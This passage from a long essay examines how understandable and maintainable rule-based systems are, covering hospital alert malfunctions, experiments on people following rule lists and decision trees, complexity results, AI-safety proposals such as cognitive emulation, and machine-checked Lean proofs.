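Users are much better at noticing a wrong alert than a missing one. In 33 of the 68 cases an alert appeared when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to appear when it should have. The true share of missing alerts is probably higher. Even wrong alerts may go unreported if staff are used to dismissing them. At the Mayo Clinic, staff overrode the eight alerts with the most overrides about 95% of the time.

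Monitoring how often each alert fires can catch failures that nobody reports. At one hospital, an outside service that assessed orders for scans lost its connection for four days. Nobody complained, but automatic monitoring flagged a fall from over 1,000 alerts a day to none.

Kassakian and colleagues tested this approach on five years of data for 226 alerts in a commercial record system. An expert picked out 21 suspicious patterns from graphs of the alerts' firing rates. The team confirmed that four were malfunctions and eight were expected changes. They could not explain the other nine, partly because the system overwrote the old version of a rule whenever someone edited it. Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions.

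The team also tried control charts, which compare an alert's weekly or monthly count with its average. A chart flags, for example, a count more than three standard deviations from the average, or eight counts in a row on the same side of it. The method suited 154 of the alerts. It flagged 18 of the 19 suspicious alerts in that group, but also 44 that the expert had considered normal, so staff would have many false alarms to investigate.

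The four confirmed malfunctions occurred over 8,300 alert-months, where one alert-month is one alert in use for one month. At that rate, any one alert would rarely fail, but a hospital with 200 alerts would have about 1.2 malfunctions a year, or 3.8 if all nine unexplained patterns were also malfunctions. These figures leave out faults that do not change the firing rate. Of the 68 malfunctions in the American classification, 37 had been present since the alert went live, so those alerts had no earlier, correct rate for comparison.

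*A Two-Phase Framework Leveraging User Feedback and Systemic Validation* (2025) combined user reports with checks of the data and rules at 14 Canadian acute care facilities. Over two years it identified seven types of malfunction, and the overall malfunction rate was below 2%. Malfunctions increased when hospitals upgraded or introduced record systems, which is consistent with the 2016 survey.

### Whether better testing would be enough

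A defender of rules could reply that these hospitals did not test their alerts properly, and there is good evidence for this. A single test patient aged two would have exposed the fault in the lead alert. Tests revealed only five of the 68 malfunctions in the American classification, but that count understates the value of testing because the researchers generally left out faults that hospitals had found and corrected before an alert went live.

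*Development to implementation to evaluation*, from September 2026, describes how researchers found a fault outside the rules while preparing a clinical trial. In the trial, an algorithm would sort patients into four groups, and an alert would appear for one group. The researchers first ran the algorithm without displaying its results and checked 25 cases against separate calculations. In four cases, vital signs were missing and the record system had recorded them as zero. The researchers added rules to exclude patients with missing values, and the next 25 cases were all correct.

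The amiodarone fault would have been harder to catch. MYCIN's developers checked changes by rerunning stored cases, but a stored patient from before November 2009 would have had amiodarone's old number, 40, so the alert would have appeared and the test would have passed. To catch the fault, staff would have had to test a patient with the new number after the drug list changed, even though nobody had edited the rule. Kassakian and colleagues thought retesting alerts after every change elsewhere in the system was probably not feasible because such changes were so frequent.

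Hospitals cannot rely entirely on tests done elsewhere. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*, from January 2026, notes that certification of American record systems did not cover each hospital's choice of medication alerts. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, from September 2026, reports that all 88 alerts from a prescription-review system were technically correct at the first hospital, but eight of 117 were technically incorrect at another. These figures exclude alerts that should have appeared but did not.

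Other programs have this problem too, so the amiodarone case does not show that rules are worse than other software. *Real-World Use of Controlled Terminologies, Ontologies, and Vocabularies for Evidence Generation*, for example, describes how updates to medical terminology change the sets of codes that researchers use to select patients from databases. The amiodarone case shows that a person can read a one-sentence rule, agree with it and still not know whether it works. Testing can show whether it works, but testing can also do this for programs that nobody can read.

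Readable rules probably still made repairs easier. Once the Boston staff knew that the amiodarone alert was failing, they corrected it within a day. Users complained about the aspirin alert almost immediately, but it took several weeks to fix because the fault was in another system.

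## Experiments and proofs on how large a rule set people can follow, 2011–2026

Machine-learning researchers have directly tested how well people follow rules, which the builders of XCON and Cyc rarely did. A machine-learning program derives a model from data, so no expert has to write the rules. Many of these models are neural networks, which compute their answers from large numbers of learned weights that nobody can understand just by reading them. As these models spread to medicine and the courts, researchers looked for alternatives that people could follow and often returned to rules.

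Two forms are common. In a rule list, the program tries the rules in a fixed order and stops at the first one that applies. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a result.

### How small a model has to be

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that rules and trees are not inherently understandable. Under its strictest definition, a model is transparent if a person can work through every calculation from the input to the answer in a reasonable time. People may disagree about what is reasonable, but human capacity is limited, so an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A weaker requirement is that each part of the model has a plain meaning, such as "blood pressure over 150". A rule list of any length can meet this requirement, much as XCON's rules stayed readable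 one at a time.

Lipton also distinguished the size of a model from the work needed to apply it to one case. A tree with ten yes-or-no questions on every path has 1,024 possible results, but a reader answers only ten questions for any one case. By contrast, if only the last rule in a list of 1,000 covers a case, a reader has to check that the other 999 do not apply.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made small size part of the design. Rudin objected to using a model that nobody understands together with a second, simpler model that explains it. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%. For important decisions, Rudin wanted a single model that people could understand, and cited psychological research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. A learning program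 can aim for this by choosing the model with the lowest value of

(share of cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model).

When size means the number of rules, λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rudin warned that methods that do not search for the best small model might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

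A program called CORELS used this approach to produce a rule list for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

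On data from Broward County, Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information, which Rudin pointed out gives staff more chances to make typing errors. If staff mistype 1% of items, about 73% of forms with 130 items will contain at least one error.

Even in this short list, whether the last line applies depends on the lines before it. It applies to a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences but not to a 22-year-old woman with three. A reader can work that out in a few seconds because there are only three earlier rules to check.

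Rudin thought that accurate small models probably exist for many problems, because a data set usually allows many different models of about equal accuracy, some of them probably simple. This argument suits predictions, where some errors are unavoidable. It does not help much when a law or a product catalogue determines what the rules must contain. XCON, for example, could not have dropped its special cases. If an exception in benefit law affects one claimant in 200, coding it can reduce the error rate by at most half a percentage point. With λ at 0.01, the learning program would leave the exception out, and the office would break the law.

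### Tables, trees and the depth of a question

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared several ways of presenting the same kind of knowledge. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) report that business students with no experience of any of the formats had to classify a case, check whether a model agreed with a statement, and decide whether two models were equivalent. The students were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with trees or written rules. ONCOCIN's doctors and programmers had also preferred tables. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, report that the students were less accurate, slower and less confident when the models were larger.

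However, a good format does not ensure that the rules are correct. Colorado kept its benefit rules in decision tables, and hundreds of them were wrong.

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver and colleagues tested how well people could use decision trees that sorted animals into classes such as birds and fish. The trees had three to eleven results. Of the 69 participants, mostly computer scientists and students, 52 answered all 98 questions. Participants classified animals correctly 98% of the time. They were right 88% of the time when asked which of an animal's properties would have to change to put it in another class. The hardest task was finding an unusual property of a class, such as that a few birds cannot fly. Experts got 89% of these questions right and students 64%.

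Difficulty depended most on how far down the tree a person had to go to answer the question. Larger trees also slowed people down, but only on nontrivial questions. This supports Lipton's distinction between the size of a model and the length of one path through it.

### Rules for feeding aliens

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which kinds of complexity cause the most trouble. They wrote rules about what imaginary aliens like to eat and which medicines they need, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A rule might be that an alien wants dairy or vegetables if it is calm. Participants did three kinds of task: choosing a suitable food or drug, checking a suggested one, and deciding whether changing one fact about the alien would change the verdict on a suggestion.

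The researchers recruited 900 people online for six experiments but kept only the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take too long over any one answer. The rule sets had at most ten lines, not counting definitions. The table gives the estimated effects on how long people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Effect on answer time |
|---|---|
| One more newly defined concept | About 6 seconds longer |
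| One more line | About 1 second longer |
| One more item in each conclusion | About 2 seconds longer |
| Repeating conditions in more lines | No clear effect |
| Writing a concept's conditions out in full instead of naming it | 8 to 13 seconds shorter |

The last result seems to contradict the Soar guidelines, which advise programmers to name conditions that several rules share. But each named concept in the experiment appeared only twice outside its definition, and participants saw each rule set briefly, so they had to look up the definition and had little chance to benefit from knowing it. In a large program, a maintainer who has learned what "is an adult" means can use that knowledge in every rule that mentions it. Lage and colleagues also cite a study in which familiar intermediate concepts sometimes helped people work faster.

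People took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed fact than to choose a food or drug, and they generally made more mistakes on those questions. More complex rules did not significantly reduce accuracy, probably because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed. Someone with a deadline might take less time and make more mistakes.

### Following a rule and noticing that it is wrong

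In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) treat predicting a model's output and detecting its errors as separate abilities. They varied how many facts a model used and whether people could see how it worked. Lage and colleagues report that in this work, which involved predicting house prices, people were worse at predicting the model's output when its explanation was longer or its workings were hidden, even after seeing many examples.

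Someone can predict an output perfectly and still miss an error. A caseworker who applied Colorado's unlawful income limit for cancer patients would have got the same answer as the computer every time, and could have noticed the mistake only by knowing the law.

People also have to read an explanation before it can help them. In an online study of systems that advise people on decisions, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 2025) were surprised to find that many participants spent little time on the explanations and did not always consider them in detail. The explanations were supposed to help users judge when to question the advice. People may read more carefully when a real patient or claimant is involved, but the caseworkers who approved wrong decisions in Colorado, Texas and California give reason to doubt that they always do.

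People can also find a rule unconvincing even when they can apply it. Fürnkranz and colleagues give examples of learned rules about which cities have a high quality of life. People gave high ratings to a rule about cities where many events take place, and low ratings to one about cities with at least one record made there and at least 22 companies or organisations. Both rules are easy to apply and fitted the data well, but the second lacks an obvious reason, as MYCIN's tetracycline rule did for readers who did not know what the drug does to teeth.

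### Conditions that do not matter

One might expect the path through a decision tree to be a good explanation of its result. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, showed that paths often contain conditions that have no effect on the result. Suppose a benefits office uses this tree:

1. Is the claimant's income low? If not, refuse aid. If so, go to question 2.
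2. Is the claimant a student? If not, grant aid. If so, go to question 3.
3. Is the claimant a carer? If so, grant aid. If not, refuse it.

A low-income student who is a carer gets aid, and the path gives three reasons: low income, student and carer. But low income and being a carer are enough, because a low-income carer who is not a student also gets aid, at question 2.

Reordering the questions does not solve the problem. If the question about carers comes before the one about students, the path for a low-income claimant who is neither will include the irrelevant fact that the claimant is not a carer. The redundancy can also be much larger. Suppose any one of 20 exemptions excuses a person from a work requirement, and each question covers one exemption. However the tree is arranged, someone who qualifies only under the last exemption on the longest path will get an explanation in which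 19 of the 20 answers are irrelevant.

Izza and colleagues proved that this redundancy can be arbitrarily large and that only a very restricted class of problems is free of it. They also found that it was widespread in trees built by several learning programs and in published trees.

A computer can remove the unnecessary conditions quickly. To test whether "student" matters, it follows both answers to question 2 while keeping the other facts fixed. Both lead to a grant, so it drops the condition. When it does the same for "carer", one answer leads to a refusal, so it keeps that condition.

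### How hard it is to find a short explanation

Removing conditions one at a time leaves an explanation with no unnecessary conditions, but a different set of facts might give a shorter one. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed comparing models by how hard it is for a computer to answer such questions about them. A question counts as easy here if computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and hard if it is at least as difficult as a large family of problems, known as NP, for which nobody has a method that is fast in every case.

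| Model | Do these facts settle the answer? | What is the smallest set of facts that does? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Easy | Hard |
| Rule list | Hard | Hard |
| Neural network | Hard | Hard |

For a tree, the first question is easy because the computer can follow every branch that the given facts leave open. The shortest explanation of a grant is the smallest set of facts that rules out every branch ending in a refusal. A tree may have many such branches, and different facts about a claimant may each rule out some of them. Finding the smallest set is harder than the first question, and is a well-known hard problem.

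Even the first question is hard to answer for rule lists. Suppose a list has 200 rules that each grant aid for some combination of facts, followed by a rule that refuses everyone else. To confirm that a low income is enough by itself, a computer must show that every combination of the other facts satisfies at least one of the 200 rules. With 30 other yes-or-no facts, there are more than a billion combinations. The question is at least as hard to answer for neural networks, because a programmer can turn any rule list into a network of similar size that gives the same answers.

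By this measure, a rule list has no clear advantage over a neural network on either question, even though each rule is readable. But the measure describes only the worst case. A computer can easily check a list with ten facts by trying all 1,024 combinations, and many larger lists have a structure that makes them manageable. Two papers from 2025 extend this kind of analysis to other models. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, by Bassan, Amir and colleagues, covers models that combine several smaller ones, and *Additive Models Explained* covers models that add up a separate contribution from each fact.

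### From ten lines to thousands of rules

The proofs also apply to large hand-written rule bases, since these can contain any of the smaller rule lists. Rules that change working memory, as in OPS5, are harder still, because no procedure can answer every question about them.

The experiments are harder to apply to XCON, which had 6,200 rules, because Lage's largest rule sets had only ten lines. Nothing in the experiment shows that response time keeps rising at the same rate up to that size. If each line did add a second, one question about XCON would take nearly two hours. The alien rules also left out the main difficulty in XCON, which was that one rule could change the facts another rule tested, so the experiments probably make rules seem easier to follow than they are in a large program.

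In other respects, these experiments may make rules seem harder to follow. XCON's maintainers had about a year to learn the program and the computers it configured, whereas Lage's participants met each rule set for the first time and knew nothing about its subject. None of the experiments required people to change a rule and find out what else the change affected, so they provide little evidence about whether rules are changeable.

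The finding about depth is probably the most useful for large systems, because it suggests that thousands of rules may be manageable if a maintainer has to follow only a few of them to answer each question. XCON's subtasks were an attempt to achieve this.

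## Proposals for readable AI and language models that read rules, 2023–2026

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and their developers cannot reliably predict what they will do. Some AI safety researchers so want to build advanced AI from manageable parts that people can follow, much as XCON divided its rules by subtask. Critics doubt that anyone can build such a system, or that people would find it easier to understand.

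### Conjecture's cognitive emulation

In February 2023 the London company Conjecture proposed building AI that solves problems the way people do. Its *Cognitive Emulation* gives the example of a system that is "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Such a system would copy the steps of human reasoning, not brain cells. Any part could be a neural network or an ordinary program, as long as it did the job of one of those steps and had no hidden side effects.

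Conjecture used the word "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone understanding how. It expected to need some Magic, but wanted developers to use as little as possible and to record where they used it and why. Similarly, programmers using the language Rust write "unsafe" around code that escapes the usual memory checks. Conjecture hoped that developers who understood the parts could limit what the whole system could do.

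Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) promised systems that "show you how they work, in language you can read and follow". Users would be able to edit how a system solved a problem, and developers would have guarantees about what it would do and why. Such systems would pass all four tests of understanding, whereas large rule bases were usually readable and often traceable but seldom predictable or easy to change.

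Suppose a benefits office built a system of this kind with four steps: extract the facts from a claimant's letter, decide whether the claimant is medically frail, apply the rules, and write a reply. An official could read the instructions for every step, and a log would show that the second step returned "not frail". But if a language model made that decision, the log would not show how the model reached it. Labelling the step as Magic would help a maintainer identify which step is hard to understand, but would not explain the decision.

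Readers on the forum LessWrong raised similar doubts about *Cognitive Emulation*. One pointed out that having many components does not by itself make a system interpretable, so developers would have to demonstrate this for a particular design. Another thought the plan resembled the AI that people tried to build before neural networks became dominant. Several wanted to know what Conjecture would build. The company had withheld most technical details to avoid helping others who were racing to make AI more powerful.

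Conjecture accepted that its path was slower. It also mentioned an awkward precedent: AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, was much stronger and in some sense simpler than the older Deep Blue, which had needed a great deal of custom human work.

### Voyager's library of skills

By December 2024 Conjecture was treating the problem as one of software maintenance. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) describes "software senescence", the state in which a program is so complex that nobody can easily add to it or repair it. This is close to Lehman's second law. Leahy and Alfour retell a former employee's story about Oracle's database, which had millions of lines of code and thousands of interacting settings. After changing one line, a programmer had to run millions of tests, which took days. Leahy and Alfour considered neural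 networks worse, because developers cannot test each part separately.

One proposal was to have language models write small, readable programs instead of acting directly. In Voyager, for example, the language model GPT-4 played the video game Minecraft by writing short JavaScript programs called skills. Later skills could call earlier ones by name, so a reader can find the connections between them much more easily than in OPS5, where rules affect one another only through working memory.

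Voyager's skill library became untidy. It had sensible skills such as "craftChest", but also "catchFiveFishSafely", "mineCopperOreWithStonePickaxe" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". The last name suggests that the library had at least two programs for mining five pieces of coal, so someone who corrected one could easily miss the other. XCON had also collected duplicates and special cases, but over months of work with experts, whereas Voyager produced these skills during a single run.

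Leahy and Alfour wanted people to review such programs before running them, watch them run and examine the logs afterwards. They also wanted to revive complexity measures such as McCabe's and were developing a new programming language. They described full cognitive emulation, the last of five phases, as speculative.

In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing, and joined the campaign group ControlAI. A company can close for reasons that have little to do with its ideas, so the closure is weak evidence against cognitive emulation. But Conjecture had not published a large system on which outsiders could test its promises.

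### Explicit models of the world

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues outlined a different proposal, which they called guaranteed safe AI. It combines a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets the specification within that model. Ideally the verifier produces a proof. People then need to understand the model and the specification, but the AI itself can remain a neural network that nobody understands.

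The amiodarone alert illustrates the main difficulty. Suppose a verifier had proved, before the drug's number changed, that the alert would appear whenever it was due. The proof would have relied on a model containing the old number. After the change, the proof would still have been valid for that model, but the alert would have failed for new patients.

Someone therefore has to keep the model accurate as the world changes, which seems feasible for a narrow machine such as an elevator. But a model of everything a general-purpose assistant might affect could easily become as large as Cyc, and its maintainers would face the same gaps and shifting meanings.

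### The case for giant matrices

A neural network stores what it has learned in matrices, which are large grids of numbers. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a LessWrong post from 2023, argues that people who want a more readable alternative are probably looking for something that doesn't exist. The argument has three steps:

1. General intelligence probably requires a huge number of simple, connected units. Brains have them, and neural networks quickly overtook the specialised programs for vision and translation on which people had spent decades.
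2. Among systems of this kind, digital networks are the easiest to study. Researchers can copy a network and read every number in it, whereas it is hard to measure even one connection in a living brain.
3. Most of the difficulty comes from the subject. Any program that can predict all kinds of human writing must represent almost everything people write about, so it would be hard to understand in any form.

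The first step fits the history of Cyc, which remained less versatile than a language model despite decades of work. The leading AI systems of 2026 are still neural networks. The post admits that this is not a proof. One reply noted that programmers had written fairly successful rules for judging chess positions before neural networks replaced those rules, and argued that work of this kind would be slower but not hopeless.

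The third step is less convincing, because a program's form clearly matters too. When McDermott's team rewrote XCON in 1980, the program did the same job with a third fewer rules, though computers were as complicated as before. One reply made a similar point about networks. It agreed that readable alternatives were probably doomed, but objected that networks have their own difficulties, such as superposition. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has units, so each unit takes part in representing many concepts. The post's author conceded that the post had made networks sound too easy to interpret.

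A correction to one of the post's examples supports that concession. The post cited an experiment in which researchers redirected a maze-solving program by changing a single value inside its network. One of them replied that in many mazes, changing that value could send the program to only about half of the locations.

Another reader imagined a version of ChatGPT that skilled programmers had written by hand, with a chess engine, a rhyme checker and a long list of facts. If someone changed the entry "Penguins live in Antarctica" to "Penguins live in Canada", penguins would start to appear in its poems about Canada and disappear from those about Antarctica. Experience with Cyc gives reason to doubt that changing a fact would be this simple. Other entries would cover what penguins eat, which animals hunt them and how cold their surroundings are, and many of these would conflict with the new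 one. Cyc's staff needed a special tool to find such conflicts. The reader also assumed that all the code would stay neat and well commented, which XCON's maintainers could not manage with 6,200 rules.

In the longest exchange under *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, one reader argued that if researchers ever succeed in explaining a network, they will have turned it into a readable program that people could in principle have written directly. The post's author answered that a program can exist without anyone being able to find it. For example, any network of a common type can be converted into a decision tree that gives exactly the same answers, but the tree may be enormous, and a direct search for it might never finish. Putting a network into symbols does not make it understandable, because a person could read such a tree one question at a time and still not understand it.

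The two sides agreed on some things. The author supported building AI from several networks connected by narrow channels, where each network would resemble one of XCON's subtasks, but expected limits on how far developers could divide a flexible system.

Researchers have since made progress with superposition. In 2024 Anthropic separated the activity in one of its language models into millions of features, many of which matched recognisable concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2025 the company traced how a model reached some of its answers, but its researchers found the results satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This work makes networks easier to trace than they were in 2023, but it does not yet let people predict how a large model will respond to an unfamiliar request, which was also the hardest test for rule bases.

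### Language models as readers of old rules

Language models can help with existing hand-written rule bases. A model can quickly describe thousands of rules in English, one by one. It can also supply knowledge that the rules leave out, such as the medical reason for MYCIN's tetracycline rule.

Asking a model why a particular organisation wrote a rule is riskier. If nobody recorded why Colorado's Medicaid rules required pregnant women to be in an "approved facility", for example, a model can only guess, and a plausible guess could persuade a maintainer to keep an unlawful rule.

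Models are also good at repairs that tests can check. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems reported in real Python projects, and a repair counts as a success if it passes the project's tests. In November 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 81% of the problems, and models have become more capable since. In a benefit system, this check is only as reliable as the tests, which may be based on a faulty specification instead of the law.

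A maintainer can check a model's explanation of a rule base by asking the model to predict what the program will do. In the example of the benefits office with rules A, B and C, a model that relied on what the rules seem to be for would predict that a low-income student with children gets a refusal and a referral. The program produces only the referral, so the explanation must be wrong. A computer can repeat this comparison for thousands of invented claimants. If the predictions match, the maintainer has good evidence that the model can predict the program's output, but must still understand the explanation to predict it without the model.

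Models do not remove the need for the older checking tools either. XCON's 6,200 rules form 19,216,900 pairs. If a model examined every pair and raised a false alarm for one in a thousand, the maintainers would have to investigate about 19,000 false alarms. It would be better to start with the network of connected rules that Lindenmayer and colleagues proposed and have the model examine only the connected pairs.

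### 43 million lines of checked proof

In mathematics, language models have written symbolic systems that no person could read in full, but a computer can still verify that they are correct. Many are in Lean, a language for writing proofs. Lean's kernel, a fairly small program, checks that every step follows from earlier ones.

The largest example is the proof that classifies the finite simple groups. A group describes symmetry, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into finite simple groups, and mathematicians have a complete list of these. The list can be stated in a sentence, but the proof that it is complete takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker treat this proof as a case for studying the role of trust and consensus in mathematics.

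In November 2024 a participant in a discussion among Lean users (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024) thought this proof was so long that it would be hopeless for people to translate it into Lean, but expected that AI might soon manage it. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company did it in 24 days that autumn, with its staff directing dozens of AI agents. The result has about 43.1 million lines, which would take a person about 30 working years to read at five seconds a line.

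The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, but a more serious one was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) reports that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, used a different argument for the theorem and wrote a paper to explain the problem, so people learned something new from the machine's check.

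Lean also avoids the fault that lost the benefits case. Each proof names the earlier results it uses, and adding a new theorem cannot make an old one false. If someone deletes a result, Lean rejects every proof that depended on it, whereas the benefits program kept running without rule B and paid the wrong people. A very large collection of proofs can therefore be traceable and safe to change even if nobody has read it all.

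But people can make safe changes without understanding why the classification is true. A mathematician who wants to understand that would do better to start with the 350-page overview by four experts, which Scientific American described in 2015 as the short version. Readers who cannot confirm every step can still learn the plan of the proof from the overview, whereas the kernel's approval shows only that each step is valid.

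### What the check covers

Lean checks a proof against a formal statement of the theorem, so people still have to make sure that the statement means what they think it does. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. Three papers, none of which had been checked in Lean, have since been retracted because of a sign error. The post describes a successful check as an important signal, but recommends further tests when AI wrote the code. In many cases, nobody had yet run these tests systematically.

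A proof checked in Lean can establish the right theorem by a different argument from the one people read. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish between finding some formal proof of a theorem and faithfully translating a written one. An AI system can do the first by changing the argument, and they report that this happened with OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down.

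Bastounis and colleagues also show that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the problem is harder than Turing's question of whether a program will stop. The result covers all possible texts, so it does not rule out good translations of ordinary papers, but someone still has to compare each translation with the original. A state that used Lean to prove its benefit rules lawful would need the same comparison, and legal prose is usually more ambiguous than mathematics.

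Colorado, for example, might have asked for a proof that its program gave food stamps to college students only if they worked at least 20 hours a week or met another legal condition. The attempt would have failed and exposed the faulty rule. But if an analyst had copied the requirement from a manual that left out the 20 hours, Lean would have accepted a proof that the faulty rule met the requirement. A lawyer could have caught the omission by reading the one-sentence requirement, without reading the program or the proof.
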